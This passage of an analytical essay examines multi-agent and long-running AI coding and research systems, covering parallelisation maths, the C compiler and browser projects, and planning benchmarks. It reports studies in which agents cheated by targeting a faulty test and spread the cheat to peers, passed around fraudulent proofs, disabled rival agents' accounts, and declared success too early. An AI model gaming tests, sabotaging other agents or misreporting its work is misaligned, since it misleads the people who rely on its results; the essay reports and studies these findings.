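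Tests with real money have gone much worse for the agents. Futurism describes an experiment that predates Opus 4.6, in which one agent ran a vending kiosk in a newspaper's offices and another acted as its chief executive. They started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. In December 2026 Andon Labs introduced a harder version, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google think up their own businesses and try to make a profit from actual customers. Fifteen businesses that Andon Labs displays had together made 12 sales and lost $2,742. Most new businesses lose money at first, so these figures are better evidence of how hard it is to find customers than of whether the agents stay on course.

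There is very little public evidence about real projects that last weeks or months, and most of it comes from company announcements and personal accounts. One of the more informative accounts is *I wrote a full optimizing compiler in a week with AI* by Biggar, a developer who has worked on the programming language Darklang since 2016. Over a Christmas break, Claude Code wrote every line of a new compiler, which turns Darklang code into something a computer can run. The compiler worked after a week and was much faster and more reliable after two. Biggar estimates that writing it alone would have taken two years, and considers the result promising but well short of production quality.

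Biggar also checked in on the agent frequently during those two weeks, and some of those check-ins may have stopped it from spending days on the wrong approach. Without a record of the corrections, nobody can tell how far the agent would have got alone.

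## When does splitting work among parallel agents help?

An agent that works alone for 19 days, as one did in MirrorCode, has to do everything in turn. Dividing the work among several agents can finish it sooner and give each agent less to keep track of. But somebody has to divide the job sensibly and fit the results together, and the agents may make choices that clash.

### Handing out parts or repeating the whole

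Usually, an orchestrator splits a task into parts and gives one to each subagent. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes such a system for answering research questions. The lead agent plans the search and saves its plan outside its context window. It then gives each subagent an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and limits on what to cover. The subagents search in parallel, each in its own context window, and send back what they find. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether it needs another round of searches. At the end, a separate agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

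Instead of splitting a task to finish it faster, a system can give every agent the whole task to make success more likely. A verifier (a test, program, model or person that decides whether a result is right) then picks the best result. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 90% success rate, the chance that at least one of six attempts succeeds is 99.9999%. If the job is instead divided into six parts, each with the same independent 90% chance, the chance that all six succeed is 53%.

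The sales project can use both methods. Six of its ten four-hour subtasks, the readers for the old systems, can run in parallel, and the other four must follow in order. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the greatest possible speed-up from parallel work. If a share *f* of the work can run in parallel and *n* workers divide it evenly, the job goes at most

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

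times as fast. Here *f* is 24/40, or 0.6, so six agents give S = 1/(0.4 + 0.1) = 2, and they can at most halve the elapsed time. With unlimited agents the formula allows a speed-up of 2.5, but only if someone finds a way to split the readers themselves.

The law also leaves out the time spent on coordination. Suppose again that agents finish each subtask in half an hour. If the orchestrator needs five minutes to write each reader's brief and another five to check each result, and does these one at a time, the reader stage takes 65 minutes instead of 30, and the speed-up falls from 2 to about 1.6.

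If each of ten subtasks has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 35%. Having two agents attempt each subtask could improve those odds, with twelve agents for the reading and two for each later step. If failures are independent and a test always identifies a correct result, each subtask succeeds 99% of the time and the whole project 90%, in the same elapsed time. But METR's repeated runs give reason to doubt that failures are independent, because agents tended to either pass a given task every time or fail it every time.

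### Where teams beat a single agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work alone and the harness joins their answers without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work, checks it and combines it.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate in rounds until they agree.
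- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also send one another some messages.

The experiments covered 260 combinations of model, benchmark and agent arrangement. Each team had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget as a single agent. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the newest were from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes below are relative to the single agent's score.

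| Kind of task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | centralised, +81% | independent, +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | decentralised, +9% | independent, −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | decentralised, +6% | independent, −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | independent, +2% | centralised, −19% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | hybrid, −2% | independent, −15% |
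| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | hybrid, −39% | independent, −70% |

The financial questions divide naturally. One agent can read the news and regulators' decisions about a merger, another can read the company's filings, and a third can study the effect on operations. A single agent ran out of time to search widely. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the last. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, a second to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to craft the wall.

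That example suggests the teams did worse because they divided a job that took one agent three steps. An orchestrator free to do the job itself would presumably have avoided much of the loss. The budget also averaged only 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, so every message between agents used a noticeable share of it. The steep losses are therefore weak evidence about dependent work that lasts for days with a budget of millions of tokens.

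Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. It held in 15 of 16 pairings of a model with the software or command-line benchmark. It failed on office tasks, where a single agent solved 63% but a decentralised team still did slightly better. The rule is also statistically less certain once the analysis accounts for there being only six benchmarks. If it holds, teams will help less on today's tasks as models improve, and will be worthwhile only on harder ones.

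Kim and colleagues also estimated how errors grow, using the agents' records to measure how much extra work coordination failures caused compared with a single agent. The factor was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised ones, which fits the idea that an orchestrator catches mistakes before they reach the final answer. Failure rates on whole tasks differed much less, by a factor they put at only about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent teams succeeded 37.0% of the time on average and single agents 46.6%, so the teams failed 1.18 times as often. Centralised teams did about as well as single agents, succeeding 46.3% of the time.

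With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents and then fell. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent at around eight agents. But total token use kept rising with team size, so eight agents may not be the cheapest or fastest choice.

### Anthropic's research system

On Anthropic's own research evaluation, Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. One task was to find all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The group found them by dividing the search, while the single agent searched slowly in sequence and failed.

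The team also used far more computation. Anthropic's agents typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the differences in performance. Anthropic says that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens. When Kim and colleagues held the budget equal, the best team gained only 9% on web research. The tests and models were different, but the contrast suggests that much of the 90% gain came from reading more. Using a team for this can still be worthwhile, because several context windows hold more text than one.

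Early versions of Anthropic's lead agent wasted effort by creating as many as 50 subagents for a simple question. When subagents were told only to "research the semiconductor shortage", one studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic responded with explicit rules: one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research. The lead agent still had to wait for the slowest subagent in each group and couldn't redirect any of them partway through. Even so, running subagents and their tools in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

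Anthropic judged most coding a poor fit for this system, because it has fewer parts that can truly run in parallel.

### Decisions that nobody wrote down

A day before Anthropic published its post, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, warned developers against such teams. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines asking for a copy of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One subagent, assigned the background, makes scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros. Another, assigned the bird, makes one that moves nothing like the original. Each interpreted its instructions reasonably, but the pieces don't fit together.

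Giving both subagents the full conversation record would prevent some of these misunderstandings, but not all, because neither can see what the other is deciding as they work. Every action involves small choices, such as which visual style to use or how to treat an unusual case, and Yan argues that conflicting choices produce bad results. Yan therefore recommends a single agent that works in sequence and summarises its record when necessary.

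The objection applies even to the six readers in the sales project. Suppose one subagent records a refund as a negative sale, and another keeps the sale and puts the refund in a separate column. Each reader passes its own tests, but if the merging step only adds up the sales, it will overstate revenue from the second system. The readers are independent only after someone has chosen a common format. If that takes two hours, the critical path grows from 20 hours to 22, but the small delay is worthwhile because it makes the other 24 hours of work safe to divide.

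Agents also struggle to pool the information they have. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were divided among them. After discussion, a majority voted for the right option in about 85% of cases when the agents ran on Claude Mythos 5, but in only 17 to 36% with the other models. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. At least for the weaker models, any benefit from the extra thinking of four agents was much smaller than the harm from splitting the information among them.

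By April 2026 Cognition had partly changed its position. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports success with teams in which several agents contribute ideas or criticism but only one writes the code. Devin can also act as a manager that divides a larger job among other Devins. This took a lot of work to get right, because managers gave overly detailed instructions with little context about the code, and agents acted as if their subagents had the same information they did. Yan still considers loose swarms of agents that negotiate with one another mostly a distraction. Large teams of agents had built a web browser and a C compiler, but this didn't change Yan's view because both projects had a simple test of success, which most real software lacks.

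### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, describes the second project. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the company, asked 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. The goal was a compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

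The agents chose their own tasks, without an orchestrator. An agent claimed a task by adding a small file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git, the version-tracking software, forced the second to choose again. Each agent worked on its own copy of the project, merged in the others' changes, uploaded the result and deleted the file. A new session with an empty context then replaced the agent. Most agents picked whatever seemed the obvious next problem, but Carlini gave a few standing roles, such as removing duplicate code or keeping the documentation up to date.

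Carlini put most of the effort into tests and feedback, because agents with a faulty test would solve the wrong problem. Carlini found good collections of compiler tests, prepared real open-source programs for the compiler to build, and added tests after watching the agents make mistakes. When new features began to break old ones late in the project, Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes. The test program printed only a few lines, to save space in the context window. It also had an option to run only 1% or 10% of the tests, since the agents would otherwise spend hours testing. Each agent had its own fixed sample, so it could notice when it had broken something, and together the samples covered all the tests.

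When 16 agents worked on a compiler in parallel, there were at first hundreds of failing tests, and each agent could fix a different one. Later, each worked on getting a different small program to compile. Compiling the Linux kernel, however, was effectively a single test. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so the team achieved no more than one agent would have.

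Carlini got the agents making progress again by using GCC, an established C compiler. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the files compiled with Claude's compiler were fine. If it failed, the agent could compile more of them with GCC until it had narrowed down the fault. This let agents look for different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those took another method. Carlini had effectively split an indivisible task into many, but this depended on a finished compiler that already did the job correctly.

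After two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, the agents had written a 100,000-line compiler. It can build a working Linux kernel for three processor families and a working copy of the game Doom, and it passes 99% of most compiler test collections. Chris Lattner, creator of the widely used LLVM compiler project, compared it to "a competent textbook implementation", according to Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*.

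The compiler still relied on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because its own code for that stage came to over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Its assembler and linker, which do the last steps of turning code into a runnable program, were buggy. Even with all its optimisations switched off, GCC produced more efficient programs. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and repairs frequently broke something else. The project shows that a team of agents can do this work, but it doesn't show how much the team added, because Carlini didn't run a comparison in which one agent spent the same $20,000 over a longer time.

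### Thousands of agents and a web browser

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used far more agents to build a web browser. Its engineer Wilson Lin describes the attempt in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) and at greater length in *Towards self-driving codebases*. Cursor first tried a single agent, which lost track of the work and kept declaring success too early. It then tried a group of agents of equal rank, which chose their own tasks and recorded them in one shared file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, but agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it, and twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three.

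Carlini's locks probably worked better than Cursor's because each one covered a single task, so no agent had to wait for access to a shared list. Cursor removed its locks, but agents that shared responsibility for everything still avoided the difficult parts and made small, safe changes.

Cursor then gave agents different roles. One version had a planner, a lead agent, workers and a judge, but it moved at the pace of the slowest worker and couldn't easily change its plan. Another gave the lead agent so many duties that it sometimes stopped handing out work or did the work itself. In the final design, a root planner divides the project among subplanners, which can divide their shares further. Planners don't write code. Each worker completes one task on its own copy of the project, without contact with other workers, and sends the planner that requested it a note on its work, findings and concerns.

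Cursor also removed an agent that checked and merged everyone's work, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. Requiring every change to be free of errors caused similar delays, because one small mistake could halt the system while many agents rushed to fix it and got in one another's way. When Cursor allowed small errors to stand until some agent fixed them, their number stayed roughly stable. However, the project may never be completely free of errors, so someone has to fix the remaining errors in a copy before release.

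Willison (2026) reports in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, an interview about the browser, that the project ran about 2,000 agents at its peak, spread over several large machines. Lin says the agents saved about 1,000 changes an hour at their fastest, during a week in which nobody intervened. The whole project held nearly 30,000 changes, so the average that week was below 180 an hour even if all of them were made then. Few changes conflicted, because the planners gave workers parts that seldom overlapped.

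People gave the agents the official web standards to consult and reference images to compare with the browser's own pages. They also rewrote the instructions as the project went on. An early instruction to implement the standards led agents deep into features that hardly anyone uses, and the first version's design proved unsuitable for a full browser. The agents also borrowed existing software that Lin thinks they should perhaps have written themselves. One added an outside JavaScript engine rather than wait for the agents who were building one.

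In the January demonstration, the browser could show Wikipedia and CNN pages a little slowly, with JavaScript switched off. Cursor never meant it for ordinary use. In a separate test, agents spent three weeks converting part of Cursor's own product from one web framework to another, adding 266,000 lines of code and removing 193,000. The new code passed early automatic checks but still needed careful human review.

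### Up to 80 agents later in 2026

In an August 2026 study of newer models working in teams, Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each group had a forum for discussion and a shared store of code. Some groups also had assigned roles or a chief executive, which made little difference. All the games were bad. They didn't run at a speed people could play, and the controls were baffling.

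The models differed more in how they worked together. In groups of 80, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes but merged few of them into the shared program, often because the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while doing a lot of work on shared files. A high merge rate alone is therefore poor evidence of teamwork, and here it didn't lead to a good game either.

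A search for security flaws suited a team better, since missing one flaw doesn't prevent agents from finding another. Anthropic let 45 agents using Mythos Preview choose where to look in 15 open-source projects, discuss their work on a forum and review one another's findings. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million. Separate agents, each assigned a section of the core code, found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million. But roughly half of the flaws the team found were outside the core code, and Anthropic considers the two methods about equally efficient within it. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so each method found some that the other missed.

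Parallel agents with conflicting instructions can sabotage one another. Anthropic asked three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about the others. In many runs, they disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts to stop one another's work. Agents using Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, but in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict either ended by force or never ended.

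### Mistakes and cheating that spread

The 53% chance that all six readers succeed assumes that agents fail independently, but copies of one model often don't. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

When agents tend to fail together, splitting a task works more often, but repeating it helps less. Suppose six agents all succeed 90% of the time and all fail the other 10%. The six readers would then all work 90% of the time, rather than the 53% expected if the agents failed independently. But six attempts at one task would all fail 10% of the time, rather than one time in a million, so the extra attempts would give no protection.

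Mistakes that spread between agents are more damaging because they also raise each agent's chance of failing. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and six frontier models. The agents got programming problems in which one test was wrong. They could submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault. The only way to pass was to write code aimed at the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

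In the first experiment, which used GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams that kept a shared record of everyone's code, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

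In a rough calculation, six agents work one after another, each with a 7% chance of cheating if no earlier agent has cheated and a 94% chance if one has. No agent cheats in 65% of teams, the same share as if each agent independently had a 7% chance of cheating. But the average number of cheaters per team is three times as high, at 1.25 instead of 0.42, because a team with one cheater usually has several.

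Rejecting a cheat didn't reliably stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid suggests that agents learn from the record how to cheat as well as that cheating is allowed, since only the cheat passed the faulty test. Warnings helped more. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. When other planted agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%.

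These rates probably exaggerate the danger in ordinary work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and few real tasks include a test that honest code can't pass. The rates also vary by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, but in another study Vaid cites, the older Opus 4.7 copied cheats much more often than GPT-5.5. Outside Vaid's experiments, The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that passed around fraudulent mathematical proofs through a library that automatically stored every accepted proof.

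Vaid's findings complicate Yan's advice that agents should share their full records, because agents that read them also see one another's shortcuts. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes. Cursor's workers also pass on notes and never contact one another. Parallel agents can learn from a short note how to record a refund without seeing all the code that a teammate got past the tests.

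## Can models divide a large problem themselves?

Parallel agents help only once a person or another agent has divided the job. When all 16 of Carlini's agents got stuck on the same bug in the Linux kernel, a person worked out how to give each of them a different bug. Cursor's planner agents divided the work on a web browser among their worker agents for a week without any help.

People might still divide large jobs for their agents because models are bad at it, or because people know things about the job that nobody has told the model. In the first case, users have to keep supplying outlines until better models arrive. In the second, a longer brief would be enough for the model to divide the job itself. It is hard to tell which reason applies by showing that a human plan helps, because a good plan usually contains both a division of the job and some knowledge about it.

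### What a good division needs

To divide a large problem, a model has to make each subtask small enough for an agent to complete reliably. It has to get the dependencies right, so that no agent starts before the results it needs exist. It also has to settle the interfaces in advance, so that each subtask passes on its result in the form the next one expects. And it has to give each part its own test, or mistakes will show up only when someone puts the parts together. Smaller subtasks are easier to do and to test, but they create more interfaces that could be wrong.

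The sales project had one reader for each of six old systems. Another plan might instead have each agent collect one kind of record (customers, products, prices, deliveries, sales or refunds) from all six systems. This plan looks just as tidy, with six parallel subtasks followed by the same four steps in order. It also has an advantage, because a single agent would decide how to record every refund.

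The new plan would probably go badly. Suppose that one of the four hours for each reader is spent learning how an old system stores its data. Under the new plan, every agent has to learn six systems, so each of these subtasks takes 3 + 6 = 9 hours, and the whole project takes 70 hours of work instead of 40.

The dependencies are wrong too. Every refund refers to a sale, so the refunds agent needs the sales agent's method of identifying sales. Waiting for it lengthens the critical path from 20 hours to 9 + 9 + 16 = 34, while guessing risks attaching refunds to the wrong sales. Testing also gets harder. A reader for one system can compare its total with that system's own revenue report, but revenue depends on both sales and refunds, so neither the sales agent nor the refunds agent could make that comparison alone.

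An agent could discover most of this by opening a few files before dividing the job. But if one system's revenue report has been wrong since a software update, and only the accountants know, better planning would not reveal the error.

### A million steps that people had already divided

Agents can complete very long tasks when people have met all four conditions for them. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a system called MAKER to solve the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. Leading models working alone had usually managed five or six disks and failed almost completely with more. MAKER solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes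 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

MAKER treats every move as a separate subtask. For each one, it calls GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. The model receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the new position, which MAKER passes to the next call. No call includes the rest of the history, so a long record can't confuse the model.

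Several calls vote on each move, and voting continues until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose that each vote is right with probability *p*, and that all the wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. Then the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For a task of *s* moves, the chance that every vote comes out right is this number raised to the power *s*. For 20 disks the formula gives:

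| Error rate of a single vote | Lead of 2 votes | Lead of 3 votes | Lead of 4 votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | almost 0% | 34% | 99% |

Without voting, even an error rate of 0.1% would mean about a thousand mistakes in a million steps. Short answers from GPT-4.1 mini were wrong roughly that often. Meyerson and colleagues required the winning answer to lead by three votes. They also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because a long answer to such a simple step usually meant that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

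Small steps also keep costs down. If each call had to make many moves, few calls would get all of them right, and the system would need far more calls to collect enough correct votes. At a 1% error rate per move, giving each call 1,000 moves instead of one would make the job more than 10,000 times as expensive, according to the paper's formulas.

The calculation assumes that errors are mostly independent. They seem to have been, since two separate runs on 10,000 sampled moves never got the same move wrong, although one of the million moves needed 18 rounds of voting. Errors may be less independent in software, where METR found that agents tend to either always fail or always succeed at a given task.

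MAKER can't show that a model would find such a division, because people chose it in advance. They decided that one step meant one move, designed the description of the position and put the strategy in every prompt. Meyerson and colleagues say that they take the definition of a step as given, and that finding the best division automatically is an open question. The strategy is the one models suggest most often when nobody provides one, but the Towers of Hanoi is a textbook puzzle with a known solution, so a model hardly has to invent anything.

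Voting wouldn't solve the problem of finding a division either, because it favors the most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose 40% of agents would divide the sales project by system, which is the better plan, and the other 60% would divide it by kind of record. If a plan needed a lead of three votes to win, the better plan would win only 23% of the time, compared with 40% if we asked a single agent.

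Very small steps can also make it harder to recover from mistakes. *LEAD* (2026) compares several ways of solving the Towers of Hanoi and a puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers. In one method, each call receives only the current position, so if one call passes on a wrong position, the next has no history that would reveal the mistake. The paper's subtitle refers to this as a "no-recovery bottleneck". When a job is divided this finely, almost every step has to be right the first time.

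### Human plans on LongCLI-Bench

*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a human plan helps models on 20 software tasks, such as building a program from scratch or adding a feature to an existing one. On average, a task involved more than 15,000 lines of code and would take an expert over 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. The researchers started with 958 university assignments and 50 jobs based on real work, then discarded those that Codex handled well, so low scores partly reflect how the tasks were selected.

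They compared five conditions:

- The agent worked alone, with one attempt.
- It had up to three rounds, and after each one it saw the results of the tests.
- It received a human plan before it started, without details of the code.
- It could ask a person for guidance up to three times. The person explained the next steps but refused to write code.
- It had both the plan and the guidance.

An agent passed a task only if the new features worked and it hadn't broken anything that worked before.

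| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | 16.7% in 18 min | 15.0% in 9 min |
| Test results | 55.0% in 44 min | 40.0% in 27 min |
| Plan | 58.3% in 15 min | 41.7% in 11 min |
| Guidance | 58.3% in 40 min | 45.0% in 26 min |
| Plan and guidance | 61.7% in 35 min | 50.0% in 22 min |

Feng and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that human help works significantly better than letting agents correct themselves, which they say brings only marginal gains. Test results more than tripled Opus 4.6's score, and its score with a plan was only 3.3 points higher than that, a difference of less than one task out of 20. Even with a plan and guidance together, neither model's lead over its score with test results was more than two tasks. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

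More strikingly, having a plan rather than none raised Opus 4.6's score by 42 points. The agent also took slightly less time than it did alone, though the times presumably leave out writing the plan. So in February 2026, a leading agent could carry out many projects that it couldn't organise by itself.

The plans may also have contained knowledge that the agent lacked. The benchmark includes a finished human solution to every task, so someone writing a plan could know which approaches fail. Test results also provide extra information, because they show what the graders check. Retrying without feedback helped much less. Opus 4.6 solved only 25% of the tasks in at least one of three independent attempts.

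Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving some agents the plan itself and others the facts behind it, in no particular order. If the facts helped as much as the plan, the agents had mainly lacked information.

Not all the failures seem to come from dividing the problem badly, either. Feng and colleagues read the records of 50 failed runs. Agents often made a superficial fix, ran the same command, saw the same error and repeated this until they ran out of steps. Others blamed the code for a fault in the computer's set-up, or broke features that had worked before. An agent that keeps repeating a failing command mostly needs to revise its plan, which may have been reasonable at first. Guidance can help with this and a written plan usually can't, although guidance added little for Opus 4.6.

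Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced both models several times, so these scores are a poor guide to what agents could do alone by December.

### When every part fits but the whole doesn't

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 120 travel tasks and 120 shopping tasks. The agents have to make the plan themselves, and the facts they need are in a database. For travel, the agent looks up trains, flights, hotels, restaurants and sights, then writes an itinerary that accounts for every minute and adds up the costs. For shopping, it fills a basket as cheaply as possible while meeting the customer's requests.

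Some requirements concern a single choice, such as a three-star hotel with a washing machine, while others concern the whole plan. In one sample itinerary, three people take the train from Hefei to Nanjing for a two-day trip that costs 2,923 yuan, including a birthday dinner at 294 yuan each. If their budget were 2,900 yuan, the plan would fail even if every hotel, restaurant and train were exactly what they asked for. A slightly cheaper dinner would fix it, but the agent has to add up the cost of the whole trip to see the problem. In the shopping tasks, a more expensive item can make the basket cheaper by qualifying it for a coupon.

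Dividing a project can go wrong in the same way. Suppose each of the six sales readers needs two hours of access to the company's old server, which is available for only six hours a night. Each subtask fits into one night, but together they take 12 hours, or two nights.

GPT-5.2 did best in the January comparison. On average, it satisfied 88.5% of the eight groups of feasibility checks, and it met all of the traveller's personal requests in 83.3% of cases. But only 35.0% of its travel plans were right in every respect. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 79.3%, 70.9% and 22.7%.

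This gap between scores on the parts and on the whole is no larger than one would expect from a long list of requirements. If GPT-5.2 had an independent 88.5% chance of passing each of the eight groups and an 83.3% chance of meeting the requests, it would get everything right 31% of the time (0.885⁸ × 0.833), slightly less often than it did. The same calculation for Opus 4.5 gives 11%, about half its actual rate. The number of requirements explains the gap at least as well as Zhang and colleagues' view that agents struggle to combine correct choices into a coherent plan.

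The better evidence comes from 140 failed plans by Opus 4.5, in which the researchers labelled each error. In the 80 travel plans, the most common error was that parts of the plan didn't fit together, which they found 101 times. They also found 86 violations of limits that the user hadn't mentioned, such as booking four people on a flight with two seats left, even though the agent could look up the number of seats. The first category is rather broad, however. It includes both overlapping activities, which make a plan impossible, and too many similar restaurants, which most travellers would forgive.

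These failures seem to depend a lot on how much the model reasons first. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2 got 0.4% of travel plans completely right, compared with 35.0% at its highest setting. That is nearly double the 18.9% that the original GPT-5 got at its highest setting, so this looks more like a skill that is improving quickly than one that language models lack. GPT-5.2 made many tool calls, though, about 224 for each travel plan.

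A travel plan is also easier to get right than a division of labour in one respect, because the agent can see every price and opening hour before it commits, whereas someone who divides a software project has to guess how long each part will take and what the agents will find.

### Proofs in which the model chose the steps

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that models can find their own intermediate steps. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found together with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. That is probably more Lean than people have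 ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs the next day.

*AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge began with a simpler version of the problem, then steered the work towards a setting in which two ideas might combine. Alpöge also says that Claude made a crucial suggestion for the later part of the proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". By Alpöge's account, a person chose at least part of the route, and the model supplied one of the main ideas.

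Claude must have chosen most of the smaller steps itself. If Alpöge had written one instruction for every thousand lines, the 17,000 instructions would have taken more than 2,800 hours at ten minutes each, or well over a year of full-time work. This is very hard to reconcile with the view that models always need a detailed human outline.

However, Lean makes such a division much easier than it would be in most other work. A mathematician can state each intermediate result, or lemma, precisely, so the interface between parts is clear. The proof records which lemmas each later step relies on, and the computer checks every part, usually long before the whole is finished. A model still has to choose lemmas that are true, provable and useful, which is the difficult part, but Lean quickly rejects a proof that doesn't work. An agent working on the sales project would not get such prompt feedback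 if it divided the work badly.

A correct proof can also be badly organised. Nobody has read all 17 million lines, and McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Some of that length may come from detours and repetition. Dividing a problem clumsily in Lean makes the proof longer but not wrong, whereas in a software project it would leave people with a program they could hardly maintain.

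Some AI proofs are easier to follow. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that AI had proved a weaker statement about the same problem, and that human experts had since made sense of the steps in the proof.

Outside mathematics, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about Cursor, describes a simulated moon landing. Claude Fable 5 planned its first flight as a mission into orbit to collect data for the next trip, and it landed on the moon after a few more attempts. The run took a couple of hours, while an Opus model had spent more than 12 hours without succeeding. The user attributed the difference to Fable considering the whole mission, while Opus considered only what had just happened and what was about to happen.

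The orbital flight is a good example of a subgoal that nobody gave the model. It doesn't bring the lander closer to the moon, and its only value is the information it provides. But this is a single story that Anthropic chose to publish, and the model may have learned the idea in training, since real space programmes also make test flights.

### What people still contribute

People may keep supplying the questions even when models could suggest them. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. When looking for a direction, the scientists often asked the model to propose what to investigate. When working on a specific research question, they typically supplied the question or idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. They followed up on about a third of their requests, such as by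 asking for a correction, and did so more often when the request needed more expertise.

These habits don't show what the model could have done alone. A scientist usually has a question before opening ChatGPT, and may care about it for reasons the model has no access to, such as having the right samples already in the freezer. The high rate of follow-ups on expert work could mean that the model does worse on that work, or that only expert requests are worth following up.

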